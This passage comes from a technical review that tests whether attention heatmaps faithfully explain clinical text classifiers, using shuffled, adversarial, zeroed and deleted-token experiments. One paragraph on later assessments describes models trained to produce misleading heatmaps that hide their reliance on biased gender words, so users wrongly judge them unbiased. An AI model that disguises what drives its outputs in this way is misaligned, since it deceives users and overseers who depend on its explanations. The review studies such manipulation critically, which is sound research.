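Jain and colleagues repeated the shuffling on models for readmission, mortality, phenotyping and surgical complications. Across this test and the adversarial search described next, they report that predictions stayed the same in a significant majority of cases. This held for LSTMs, convolutional encoders and a simple encoder that processes each word separately.

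### Searching for the most different heatmap

A random shuffle may miss the alternatives that do the most damage to a heatmap's credibility, so Jain and Wallace also searched for them on purpose. For each text they looked for k sets of weights, α⁽¹⁾ to α⁽ᵏ⁾, that maximise

Σᵢ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α) + 1/(k(k − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

while moving the output by no more than 0.01. The first term pushes the new weights away from the original ones, and the second pushes them away from one another. In practice they let an optimiser break the 0.01 limit at a heavy penalty, then discarded any result that still broke it. The score for a text is the largest JSD among the sets that remain.

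In the toy note, the attention weights can change without changing the prediction at all. Putting all the attention on the full stop leaves the probability at 0.905, because the full stop's score equals the original weighted sum. So does putting 0.65 on "metformin" and 0.35 on "pain", since 0.65 × 4 − 0.35 × 1 = 2.25. The JSD from the original heatmap is 0.27 for the first and 0.28 for the second. The JSD between the two is 0.69, the maximum, because they have no highlighted words in common. A reader could conclude from the first heatmap that a punctuation mark decided the prediction, and from the second that the drug name did.

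On real texts the search often came close to the maximum. The weights were only slightly harder to manipulate in texts where one weight dominated. Jain and Wallace conclude that nobody can say the model made a prediction *because* it put its weight on certain words if it would have made the same prediction with the weight elsewhere.

For positive diabetes notes, the search again found only similar heatmaps, while for negative notes it found very different ones. This is unsurprising. If nothing in a note points to diabetes, the hidden states probably all score well below zero, and so does any average of them. But if three mentions of insulin score far above everything else, moving weight away from them lowers the average.

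This exception may matter more in practice than Jain and Wallace allow. A coding tool highlights words for the codes it proposes, so a coder mostly sees heatmaps for positive predictions, and the words for many diagnoses are as explicit as those for diabetes. However, the evidence for the exception comes from diabetes alone. There is less reason for optimism about forecasts. In a MIMIC example from Jain and colleagues, the search redistributed attention over a note containing terms such as "tracheobronchomalacia" and "respiratory failure", and the output changed only from 0.694 to 0.699.

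### Replacing the learned weights with log-odds

Jain and colleagues added a test in which the replacement weights have a clear meaning of their own. They fitted a logistic regression to the word counts in the notes, which gives every word in the vocabulary one coefficient, its log-odds. A word has a large coefficient, positive or negative, if its presence shifts the odds of the outcome a lot. They took the size of the coefficient at each position, ignored its sign, and turned these numbers into weights with softmax:

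αᵢ = exp(|βᵢ|) / Σⱼ exp(|βⱼ|)

where βᵢ is the coefficient of the word at position i. Such weights take no account of context, so "pain" counts the same after "denies" as after "severe".

They used the log-odds weights in two ways. One was to train the LSTM normally and swap the weights in only for testing. The other was to fix the weights from the start of training, so the rest of the network could adapt to them. The table gives the AUC.

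| Task | No attention | Learned weights | Log-odds at test only | Log-odds from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Death within a year | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Phenotyping | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

An LSTM trained with log-odds weights does about as well as one that learns its own weights, even though the two sets can differ considerably. The gains on the surgery tasks are probably noise, because the test sets contain only 48 knee patients and 75 hip patients with complications.

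Jain and colleagues say that swapping the attention weights at test time doesn't significantly degrade performance on most datasets, but this seems to understate the drop on two of the five. The area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on how well a model picks out the positive cases, fell from 0.47 to 0.41 for mortality and from 0.58 to 0.48 for phenotyping.

A similar AUC over thousands of patients doesn't mean that each patient's prediction stayed the same, although in one note printed in the paper the prediction changed only from 0.798 to 0.800. Log-odds weights are also far from arbitrary, because they favour words associated with the outcome. The result is therefore good evidence that several sensible weightings work about equally well, but weak evidence that the weighting doesn't matter.

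### Setting weights to zero

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a chosen attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and ran the classifier again. Without the rescaling, the averaged vector would shrink towards zero, unlike the vectors the classifier was trained on.

In the toy model, zeroing a token's weight is the same calculation as removing the token, and doing so for "metformin" gives 0.818. In a real network the two tests differ, because zeroing the weight of "metformin" leaves traces of the word in the neighbouring hidden states. Serrano and Smith therefore test only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states that reach the attention layer, which they call the lowest standard one might expect attention to meet.

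Serrano and Smith used non-clinical text. Their models sorted Yahoo Answers questions by topic and predicted the ratings in IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews, with five or ten possible classes. In the main models, the final attention layer weights whole sentences. Serrano and Smith set either the largest weight or a random other one to zero and counted how often the predicted class changed, which they call a decision flip. The table gives the results as percentages of texts.

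| Dataset | Only the largest weight flips it | Only the random weight flips it | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

The largest weight clearly matters more than a random one, but in at least 84% of the texts neither affected the decision, even though the average text has only 4 to 16 sentences. This is partly because the texts repeat information. If several sentences each show that a question is about sport, the model can reach the same decision without any one of them. Discharge summaries are also repetitive, so the same is likely to happen with them.

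To deal with repetition, Serrano and Smith zeroed weights one after another until the decision flipped. A good ranking should flip it after few removals. They compared four orders: by attention weight, by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight, by the product of the two, and at random. The attention order usually needed fewer removals than the random order, but often more than the gradient order. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the texts that needed fewer removals with the gradient order outnumbered those that needed fewer with the attention order by at least 1.6 to 1.

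Ranking weights by gradient has an advantage in this test, because the gradient measures the effect of changing a weight, which is what the test does. Even so, in 14 of the 24 models, zeroing the largest attention weight flipped more decisions than zeroing the weight with the largest gradient. Attention did worst at identifying the group of positions that together support a decision, which is what a heatmap with a dozen coloured words appears to show.

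The type of encoder strongly affected how many attention weights Serrano and Smith had to remove before the model's decision changed. When a recurrent encoder fed an attention layer over individual words, they often had to remove a large share of the weights, and the words with high weights were often not the reason for the decision. With a convolutional encoder, which mixes in only two neighbours on either side of each word, decisions changed after far fewer removals. With no encoder, they changed after fewer still, and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did. A recurrent encoder seems to spread the evidence from a few words over many hidden states, which would let the attention layer draw on almost any of them.

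### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter responded to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They were convinced by the evidence that attention correlates weakly with other importance scores, but they made two main objections to the altered weights.

"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) argues that the attention weights depend on the rest of the model, because the network learned to compute them together with everything else. Jain and Wallace broke this connection by replacing the learned weights with their own. They also searched for new weights separately for each text, so no single trained model produced the alternative heatmaps. Nobody had shown that a network could learn to produce such weights, and weights that no trained model would produce are a poor alternative explanation for the prediction.

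They also object that an explanation need not be the only one, and write that attention provides "an explanation; not *the* explanation". In a two-class task, the network combines all its hidden states into a single number, and an average movie review has 179 hidden states. With 179 weights to adjust and one number to match, it would be surprising if no other set of weights produced the same number.

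In the toy note, the full stop supplied 0.40 × 2.25 = 0.90 of the weighted sum of 2.25. This accurately describes how the model arrived at its output, although the output would have been the same without the full stop. Wiegreffe and Pinter think that such a description can have value as an explanation. Jain and Wallace want "the model predicted this because of its attention weights" to mean that different weights would have led to a different prediction.

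Jain and Wallace anticipated some of this. They acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights, and that a prediction can have several valid explanations, but they maintained that the model should then highlight all of them. This may be too strict for a coder. If a summary mentions diabetes in two places, a highlight on either is enough to check the code. But a heatmap that leaves out half the causes is a problem for someone investigating why a model made an error.

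### Uniform weights, other seeds and a simpler model

Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that the original experiments had no baseline for how much attention weights normally vary. They proposed four tests and ran them on LSTMs, using the diabetes and anaemia tasks as well as reviews and news articles.

They first tested whether each task needs attention at all by fixing every weight at 1/n for a text of n tokens and retraining the model. On two news datasets, F1 fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped those datasets because attention cannot explain much if the model can do without it. Of the six tasks, the clinical ones had the largest losses, with F1 falling from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia. One reason may be that an even average over a summary of about 1,900 tokens dilutes the few words that matter.

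For the second test, they trained the same model from eight random seeds and measured how much the heatmaps differed. On negative diabetes notes, the weights varied widely from seed to seed. This weakens Jain and Wallace's evidence, because the very different heatmaps that the adversarial search finds for those notes are similar to what ordinary retraining produces. But it hardly supports trusting the heatmaps, since the words a user sees highlighted would depend on the random seed.

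The third test puts the LSTM's attention weights into a simpler model that processes each word independently of its neighbours. The simpler model must use these weights to average its words in both training and testing. If the LSTM gives more weight to useful words, its weights should improve the simpler model's predictions. The table gives the F1 scores, including those for weights from an adversary described below.

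| Model | Weights | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | learned | 0.775 | 0.938 |
| LSTM | uniform | 0.706 | 0.899 |
| Simple model | uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Simple model | its own, learned | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Simple model | from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Simple model | from the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 |

On diabetes, the LSTM's weights raise the simple model's score from 0.404 to 0.753. That is higher than the simple model scores with weights it learns itself, and higher than an LSTM scores with uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the learned weights carry information about which words matter that isn't specific to the model that produced them. The anaemia task provides weaker evidence because the simple model already scores 0.873 with uniform weights, which leaves little room for improvement.

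I would expect the weights to help for another reason too, which has nothing to do with good evidence.

 

The attention layer computes its weights after the LSTM has read the whole note, so the position of the weights may reveal the LSTM's prediction. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a review of the dispute by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), describes a shortcut of this kind. If someone adds meaningless tokens such as A, B and C to every document, a network may learn to treat one of them as a sign of the positive class. A simple model that receives these weights could then score well even though the highlighted tokens are worthless as evidence. A high score for the guided model therefore shows that the weights are informative about the diagnosis, but not that the highlighted words drove the LSTM's prediction.

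### An adversary trained as a whole model

The fourth test answers Wiegreffe and Pinter's own objection about inserted weights. They trained a complete second model to give the same predictions as the original while using different attention weights. For each text, its training minimises

TVD(pₐ, p_b) − λ × KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the adversary, b is the original model and λ sets how strongly training rewards different weights. One set of parameters now has to produce the misleading heatmaps for every note.

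| Task | λ | Mean JSD from the original weights | Mean change in output (TVD) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0 | 0.098 | 0.012 | 0.779 |
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.775 |
| Diabetes | 0.001 | 0.646 | 0.051 | 0.690 |
| Diabetes | 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.069 | 0.643 |
| Anaemia | 0 | 0.056 | 0.008 | 0.936 |
| Anaemia | 0.0005 | 0.481 | 0.017 | 0.942 |
| Anaemia | 0.001 | 0.576 | 0.030 | 0.938 |
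| Anaemia | 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.086 | 0.872 |

The attention weights can change up to a point without lowering F1. The diabetes adversary reaches a mean JSD of 0.409 with the same F1 as the original model. For comparison, moving all the attention in the toy note onto the full stop gives a JSD of 0.27. F1 falls as the weights diverge further. At a JSD of 0.646, the diabetes model's F1 is 0.690, below the 0.706 of an LSTM with uniform weights, so a model forced that far from its normal heatmap would do better without learned attention.

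Both sides can find support in these figures. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the search on individual texts considerably exaggerated how easy the weights are to manipulate. They add that the diabetes adversary's weights are poor guides for the simple model, which scores 0.503 with them and 0.753 with the original weights. But they also confirm that a properly trained model can match the original's predictions with quite different attention, and say this should make people cautious about looking for the one true, faithful account of a prediction.

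The averages combine two classes of notes that behave differently. Four in five of the diabetes test notes are negative, and their weights vary most. When Wiegreffe and Pinter separated the classes, the positive diabetes notes were the hardest to manipulate of any group. Although the two papers take opposing positions, Jain and Wallace had found the same with both of their methods.

### Tasks with one text and tasks with two

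Most of these experiments test the classification of a single text. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argue that this explains much of the disagreement. They shuffled the attention weights of models trained on several kinds of task. For single reviews and news articles, accuracy fell by between 0.9 and 7.8 percentage points with a standard attention layer. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell by 41 points, from 75.7% to about 35%, which is close to guessing among the three possible answers.

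Their explanation is that with a single text, each position's score depends only on its own hidden state and a fixed learned vector. The attention layer then works like a gate that scales each hidden state up or down, and they claim that its weights don't reflect the model's reasoning. With two texts, the weights on one depend on what the other contains, and the model cannot perform the task without them.

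The size of the effect is convincing, but calling the layer a gate settles less than they suggest about whether the highlighted words matter to the prediction. A gate that let through only "metformin" would be an excellent guide to the prediction. A large loss of accuracy after shuffling the weights shows that they matter as a set, but not that the darkest word matters most.

By their criterion, medical coding belongs with the single-text tasks, because the vector that label-wise attention uses for each code is fixed once training ends. The clinical results fit this classification only loosely, since uniform weights reduce performance more on the diabetes task than on any of the review or news datasets that Wiegreffe and Pinter tested.

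### Later assessments

Later reviewers have not settled the dispute. Bibal and colleagues cite work that sides with Wiegreffe and Pinter on the inserted weights, on the grounds that a network with manipulated attention no longer counts as a trained model. They also cite a philosophical objection by Grimsley and others that is a problem for both sides. The objection is that a causal claim about attention would require isolating its effect on the output from that of all the other components, which nobody can do in a neural network. If this is right, attention weights alone cannot be a causal explanation, however they are altered.

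Developers who want to hide what a model relies on can also train the whole model to produce misleading heatmaps. Bibal and colleagues describe experiments in which Pruthi and others used data with a gender bias and penalised attention on words such as pronouns. The model's predictions still relied on these words, but the pronouns disappeared from the heatmaps, and users wrongly concluded that the model was unbiased. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary had to copy another model's predictions, whereas this training only had to keep attention low on certain words.

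Bibal and colleagues consider how to measure faithfulness an open question, and they criticize most contributions for relying on one or two tasks that the researchers chose themselves. A year later, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023), written for a workshop on interpretable machine learning in healthcare, still described the debate as ongoing. Chaszczewicz concludes that attention comes with no guarantee that holds regardless of the task, so evidence from one application doesn't carry over to the next.

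That applies to current coding models as well, since none of these clinical experiments used label-wise attention. Someone could shuffle or zero PLM-ICD's label-wise weights in the same way, one code at a time, while keeping its hidden states fixed. The test is less clean for the attention inside its transformer encoder, because changing those weights also changes the hidden states.

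## Deleting the highlighted words from the note

When Serrano and Smith set a word's attention weight to zero, the hidden states of the surrounding words still contained information about it. Deleting the word from the note removes that information too.

A researcher deletes the words that the heatmap colours most strongly, runs the model again and records how far the predicted probability falls. The researcher then repeats the test on the original note, deleting the same number of randomly chosen words. If the highlighted words matter, deleting them should lower the probability much more than random deletion does. Unlike leave-one-out scoring, this test deletes all the highlighted words together.

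### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Most researchers report two measures from ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers that Jay DeYoung and others published in 2019. If x is the whole note and Tₖ is the set of k tokens with the most attention, then

comprehensiveness(k) = p(x) − p(x without Tₖ)

sufficiency(k) = p(x) − p(Tₖ alone)

Comprehensiveness is high if the prediction depends on the highlighted tokens. Sufficiency is low if the model produces the same output from those tokens alone.

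In the five-token note, the full stop and "metformin" have the most attention. Deleting both leaves a rescaled weighted sum of 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5, and the probability of diabetes falls from 0.905 to 0.622, so comprehensiveness is 0.282. Keeping only these two tokens gives a sum of 2.10 / 0.70 = 3 and a probability of 0.953, so sufficiency is −0.048. The table also gives results for one and three highlighted tokens. Its last column is the average fall over every possible set of the same size, which is the expected fall from deleting that many tokens at random.

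| Highlighted tokens | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Average fall for random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 0 | 0 | 0.009 |
| full stop, metformin | 0.282 | −0.048 | 0.032 |
| full stop, metformin, takes | 0.636 | −0.039 | 0.089 |

Deleting the full stop alone doesn't change the probability, while deleting a random token changes it slightly. But deleting the full stop together with "metformin" lowers the probability much further than deleting "metformin" alone, which gave 0.818. Without the drug name, the remaining tokens have an average score of 1.5, well below the full stop's 2.25. The effect would probably be smaller with a real encoder, because the full stop's score would drop without "metformin" in the text.

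The negative sufficiency score means that the model is more confident with only the two highlighted tokens than with the whole note. Lower is better, so this counts as a good result. But the score is negative because the heatmap leaves out "denies" and "pain", which count against diabetes. A heatmap can therefore get a good sufficiency score even when it omits evidence against the prediction.

Sufficiency also measures whether the words can produce the prediction by themselves, which may differ from how much they affected it in the full note. A model that receives only the word "endocarditis" will probably predict endocarditis, but this doesn't show that it relied on that word in a note that also mentioned bacteria in the blood.

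No value of k is obviously right, so researchers usually average over several:

average comprehensiveness = (1/K) Σₖ₌₁ᴷ [ p(x) − p(x without Tₖ) ]

and likewise for sufficiency. The average comprehensiveness is also called AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve. For the toy note with K = 3 it is 0.306, compared with 0.043 for random tokens.

Edin and colleagues use a variant of these measures for their modified PLM-ICD. They replace tokens with a mask token, divide each fall in probability by the original probability, and count any rise as zero. The toy note's sufficiency would then be 0 instead of −0.048. They stop at the top 100 tokens. When they included every token, comprehensiveness was close to one and sufficiency close to zero, and they could hardly tell explanation methods apart.

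### Random deletion as a control

A fall in probability means little unless it is compared with the fall from deleting random words, because a model may become less confident whenever a note loses text. Miok, Klemen and colleagues made this comparison in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2025). They trained ModernBERT, a transformer, on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether a hospital stay would be longer than the median. In 20 notes, they deleted the ten tokens that LIME ranked highest, one after another, and then did the same with random tokens.

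Deleting the first one or two LIME tokens usually caused a sharp fall in confidence, but deletions after the third or fourth made little difference. Random deletion lowered confidence more gradually. Although the rankings came from LIME and not from attention, the result is a reason to be cautious about any heatmap with many coloured words, because most of the ten tokens had almost no effect of their own.

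The curve may flatten because the lower-ranked words don't matter, or because LIME ranked them too high and missed others that do. The second explanation is plausible given a result in *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, where Naylor, French and colleagues (2021) applied LIME to a logistic regression that predicts death in hospital from MIMIC-III notes. The true contribution of each word in such a model is known, and in their example only two words were on both the true list and LIME's.

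Random deletion is also easy to beat. Most words in a discharge summary are irrelevant to any one code, so almost any method that prefers medical terms should do better than chance. Mullenbach and colleagues' text-matching method, which picks the words most similar to a code's official description, would probably do so without any access to the model. Beating random deletion shows that a heatmap includes some words that matter, but to show that attention adds anything, a researcher would also have to compare it with a text-matching method like this one.

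### Deleting tokens from three coding models

Li and colleagues ran deletion tests on CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD, using MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. For each dataset, they tested the full set of codes and a subset with only the 50 most common. They ranked the tokens by attention, then either deleted the top ones or kept only those, with cut-offs from 200 to 2,000 tokens and from 10% to 90% of the note. They trained all the models with a single seed.

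Their version of the two measures uses the model's accuracy over the whole test set instead of the probability. For the full code set, accuracy is measured as precision at 8, the share of correct codes among the eight with the highest predicted probability. The table gives the results for MIMIC-IV, in per cent.

| Model | Whole note | Only the top 200 tokens | Without the top 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
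| CAML | 66.1 | 48.4 | 54.8 |
| LAAT | 69.0 | 60.5 | 18.7 |
| PLM-ICD | 69.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 |

For PLM-ICD, 200 tokens make up 11 to 16% of the text, depending on the dataset. The model loses about 10% of its precision on the full code set when it is given only these tokens. It loses 48% when they are deleted, compared with 73% for LAAT and 17% for CAML.

Li and colleagues state that keeping only 200 tokens lowers PLM-ICD's precision by 10% on the 50 most common codes and by 25% on the full set. The two figures appear to be swapped, since the fall from 69.8 to 63.1 on the full set is a loss of 10%. Missing words are also unlikely to explain the 25% loss. On the 50 most common codes, precision at 5 was 49.7% with 200 tokens and only 51.7% with 2,000, which is about 91% of the text. F1, pooled over all predictions, fell only from 73.4% with the whole notes to 70.1% with 200 tokens. The researchers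 may have calculated precision differently for the whole notes, which would explain the gap.

Li and colleagues compared the models with one another and did not report a random control, but their tables show the effect of deleting the tokens with the most attention and those with the least. Deleting the 10% of tokens with the most attention lowered PLM-ICD's precision from 69.8% to 37.0%, while deleting the 10% with the least lowered it only to 68.7%. LAAT's precision fell from 69.0% to 21.7% with the first deletion and to 68.7% with the second. This is good evidence that attention in these models separates useful tokens from useless ones, at least at the two ends of the ranking.

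It is weaker evidence about the words a coder would see highlighted. Medically trained annotators marked up 150 summaries for Li and colleagues and found an average of 2.4 pieces of evidence per code, each about 5 tokens long, or 13 tokens in total. The smallest fixed cut-off in the deletion tests is 200 tokens, so a heatmap could pass even if its dozen darkest tokens were all irrelevant.

Precision at 8 is also a poor measure of how deletion affects any single prediction. If deletion lowers a code's probability from 0.99 to 0.60 but the code stays among the top eight, precision doesn't change. If the model wrongly assigned a code because of a highlighted word, deleting the word might remove the error and raise precision, in which case a heatmap that correctly identified the cause would score worse.

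The choice of accuracy measure can change which model looks better. Macro F1 gives rare codes the same influence as common ones. When PLM-ICD kept only its top 200 tokens, its macro F1 on the full set fell from 19.7% to 6.7%, a loss of two thirds. LAAT's fell from 20.9% to 12.8%, so LAAT has better sufficiency than PLM-ICD by this measure. The highlighted tokens seem to be enough for many common codes but not for many rare ones.

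Li and colleagues suggest that PLM-ICD withstands deletion better than LAAT because pretraining helps it find relevant information in the remaining text. Its attention may instead rank the tokens less well, so that deletion misses more of the evidence. The sufficiency results somewhat support the first explanation, since PLM-ICD's top 200 tokens contain enough information for most of its common codes. But a low comprehensiveness score alone can't show whether the remaining text still holds enough evidence for the prediction or the heatmap marked the wrong words.

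### A deletion test for diagnosis prediction

van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2022), in *This Patient Looks Like That Patient*, used a similar test for forecasting. Their model, ProtoPatient, reads an admission note and predicts which of 1,266 diagnoses the patient will have at discharge. It uses label-wise attention to build one vector per diagnosis, then measures how far this vector is from a learned prototype, a vector that represents a typical patient with the diagnosis. A smaller distance gives a higher probability.

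The ProtoPatient paper masked the 10% of tokens with the most attention, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and measured the model's AUC at each step. The final score is the area under the curve of these AUC values, so a lower score means that AUC fell faster and the highlights were more faithful. The calculation takes a lot of compute, so the paper limited it to sepsis, bleeding in the brain and pneumonia. ProtoPatient's attention scored lower on all three diagnoses than four other methods, including LIME and the product of gradient and input.

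van Aken and colleagues say this proves that ProtoPatient's highlights are more faithful. The experiment can't support such a strong conclusion, because they applied the four other methods to a different model, a transformer called PubMedBERT. ProtoPatient's accuracy may fall faster simply because ProtoPatient copes less well with masked text. They had also trained a PubMedBERT with label-wise attention for another experiment, so they could have compared attention with LIME and gradients inside a single model.

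### Repeated facts in a note

A discharge summary often records the same fact several times. In one summary, Li and colleagues' annotators marked "Plavix", "aspirin" and "clopidogrel" in several places for the code that covers long-term use of drugs that prevent blood clots. Plavix is a brand name for clopidogrel, and the drug appears under one of these names in the account of the hospital stay and in both medication lists. If a heatmap highlights only one of these mentions, deleting it still leaves all the others in the model's input.

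If a model needs only one of a note's two mentions of diabetes and the heatmap highlights the first, deleting that mention gives a comprehensiveness of zero, as if it were irrelevant. Deleting everything else gives a sufficiency of zero, the score of a perfect explanation. Low scores on both measures are therefore a sign that the note may repeat the evidence. PLM-ICD's results look like a milder version of this pattern.

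Deleting every copy of a highlighted word would help only partly, because a clinical note can indicate the same condition in different words. The annotators marked "HTN" as well as "hypertension" for high blood pressure, and "Digoxin", a heart drug, as evidence of an irregular heartbeat. A search for identical words would miss these related terms. A researcher could group them with a medical dictionary, but the test would then depend partly on the dictionary's quality.

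### Text unlike the training data

A note with its most important words missing is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model's output may change because the text is strange and not because evidence is missing. Deletion can also change the meaning of what remains. Removing "denies" from "denies pain" creates a complaint the patient never made, and the new probability reflects that false statement.

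Miok and colleagues demonstrated the problem using an invented note about a 65-year-old woman with diabetes, kidney disease and chest pain. They used LIME to make 500 versions with random words missing, and for 86 of these the model still predicted a long stay with a probability above 0.75. One version without "hypertension", "kidney", "chest", "dyspnea" and "troponin" scored 0.778. They regard such confident outputs for broken text as a fundamental flaw of methods that delete words.

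This demonstration is less conclusive than it looks. The model had learned only from patients with kidney stones, and the invented patient has none, so even the intact note was unlike the training data. High confidence also doesn't prove that the model malfunctioned, because a model that relies on a few words will stay confident as long as those words are present, even if the grammar is broken. The output alone doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

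One remedy is to restrict what can be deleted. In *TT-XAI*, Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025) let LIME remove only keywords and medical terms, which leaves the surrounding sentences mostly intact, and report that this improves the explanations' scores on a deletion test. But the restriction could hide failures that the test should find, because a test that never deletes a token can't detect whether the model uses it. In the earlier experiment on the same kind of notes, LIME's most frequent top tokens included underscores, numbers and the word "Your", which this restriction would keep from being deleted.

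A test can also replace the highlighted words instead of deleting them. Naylor and colleagues gave each token a 10% chance of replacement by one of its ten nearest neighbours in vector space. They were measuring how much explanations change when the text changes slightly, but a deletion test could use the same method. Replacement keeps the text more natural, though it may preserve the evidence. A close neighbour of "metformin" is likely to be another diabetes drug, so the prediction could stay the same even if the model depends heavily on the word.

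### Masks, units and cut-offs

Researchers also have to decide how to remove a token. Deleting it moves all the later words forward. In PLM-ICD, which splits a note into segments before encoding it, this shifts the segment boundaries and can change the hidden states of words far from the deletion. Replacing it with a mask token keeps the other words in place, but the model still has to process the mask as input.

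The two options can give different scores even in the toy model. Suppose a masked token keeps its attention weight and has a score of zero. Masking the full stop and "metformin" then leaves a weighted sum of 0.15 and a probability of 0.537, so comprehensiveness is 0.367 instead of 0.282. The ranking of tokens is the same in both cases.

Newer models split words into pieces, so it matters whether the researcher deletes pieces or whole phrases. Deleting one piece of "endocarditis" may leave enough of the word for the model to recognise it, or may leave a meaningless fragment. Deleting whole phrases avoids this problem, but the researcher has to decide where each phrase begins and ends. Longer phrases also remove more text, so a fair random control must delete phrases of the same length as the highlighted ones.

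The cut-off can determine which method scores higher. In the toy note, leave-one-out scores rank "metformin" first and "pain" second. With one deletion, this order gives a comprehensiveness of 0.087 and attention gives zero. With two, it gives 0.033 and attention gives 0.282. The leave-one-out score falls at the second deletion because the ranking ignores whether deleting a word raises or lowers the predicted probability, and deleting "pain" makes diabetes more probable. A published comparison at a single cut-off could therefore favour either method, which is a good reason to report the whole curve.

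### Deletion scores from different models

Averaged deletion scores can also mislead when they are used to compare heatmaps from different models. For example, two models might each output either 0.9 or 0.1 for the earlier note with two mentions of diabetes. The first outputs 0.9 if the note contains at least one mention, and the second only if it contains both. Both heatmaps correctly mark the two mentions and nothing else. After one mention is deleted and then the other, the first model's probability is 0 and then 0.8 below its original value, an average drop of 0.4. The second model's is 0.8 below both times, an average drop of 0.8. The second heatmap therefore scores twice as high, although no ranking of the words could score better for either model.

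*Normalized AOPC* (2024) uses toy models to make the same general point, that the way a model combines its evidence sets the lowest and highest scores any explanation of it can get. A score of 0.4 is hard to judge without knowing those limits. The paper argues that this undermines the conclusions of many influential studies that compared deletion scores across models.

Its solution is to place each score between the limits for that model:

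normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Both heatmaps in the example above then score 1. For the five-token note with K = 3, the best deletion order gives 0.335 and the worst gives −0.044. Attention's score of 0.306 becomes (0.306 + 0.044) / (0.335 + 0.044) = 0.92, so its ranking is close to the best possible for this model, even though it ranks a full stop first.

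Finding the limits takes the most computation. A computer can try all 120 deletion orders for five tokens in an instant, but trying every order for a discharge summary of 2,000 tokens is impossible. *Normalized AOPC* acknowledges this problem and calls for faster measures that still allow comparisons between models. An approximate search is possible, but it may miss the best or worst order, which would make the normalised score slightly wrong.

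The objection applies to both clinical studies, because van Aken and colleagues compared ProtoPatient with PubMedBERT, and Li and colleagues compared three coding models with different encoders. In their main figure, Li and colleagues divide by each model's original precision, which adjusts for the starting level but not for how a model combines repeated evidence. Their results are more useful for comparing the most and least attended tokens within one model than for deciding which model's attention is more faithful.

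Edin and colleagues make the same objection to two earlier studies, which concluded that models trained to resist small changes in their input have more faithful explanations. The objection also weakens some of Edin and colleagues' own comparisons, because they report deletion scores for models trained in different ways.

### Retraining after deletion

A model that has never seen text with missing words can be retrained on such text. Sara Hooker and others introduced this approach for image classifiers and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Andreas Madsen and others adapted it to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP by Recursively Masking Allegedly Important Tokens and Retraining* (2022).

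The researcher starts with a trained model and an importance score for every token in the training and test sets. They mask the 10% of tokens with the highest scores in each text, train a new model from scratch on the masked texts and measure its accuracy. They then repeat this with a second new model, masking random tokens instead. If the scores identify informative tokens, the first new model should be less accurate than the second. Both were trained on masked texts, so unfamiliarity with masking no longer explains the difference.

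Redundant words remain a problem in this basic version. Suppose every note about diabetes contains both "metformin" and "insulin", and the original model uses only "metformin". When "metformin" is masked, the new model learns to use "insulin" instead, and accuracy hardly falls. The heatmap then looks wrong even though it correctly highlighted the word the original model used.

Madsen and others therefore recalculate the importance scores after each round of training. The new model's scores should now point to "insulin", so the next round masks that as well, and accuracy finally drops. They tested four kinds of importance score, including attention, on eight datasets, among them the MIMIC diabetes and anaemia tasks that Jain and Wallace used. The models were LSTMs with attention and RoBERTa, a transformer. They found that a score's faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, and no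 single method was reliably best. This fits the disagreement between the earlier experiments, most of which covered only one type of model.

With retraining, however, the test measures whether the highlighted words contain information about the diagnosis that a new model can't easily find elsewhere in the note. The original model might have ignored some of this information, or relied on words that a new model can do without. The result also describes a method's performance over a whole dataset, so a clinician can't use it to judge whether the heatmap for one patient is correct.

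The positions of the masks could also reveal the original model's prediction, as attention weights can when another model receives them. For example, a new model could learn that a mask in the medication list usually means diabetes. It would then stay accurate without the highlighted words, and the importance scores would look worse than they are.

The amount of computation is a further obstacle for medical coding. With label-wise attention, each code would need its own masked copy of the dataset and its own series of training runs, so a researcher could realistically test only a few codes.

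## Why a strongly highlighted word can have little effect

In the five-token note, the full stop has the largest attention weight, but deleting it leaves the probability of diabetes at 0.905. Averaging alone is enough to explain this. In real models, a highlighted word can also have little effect because the encoder moves information between words before the attention layer, and because the weight doesn't measure the direction of the word's effect or the size of the vector it multiplies.

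### Words that score close to the average

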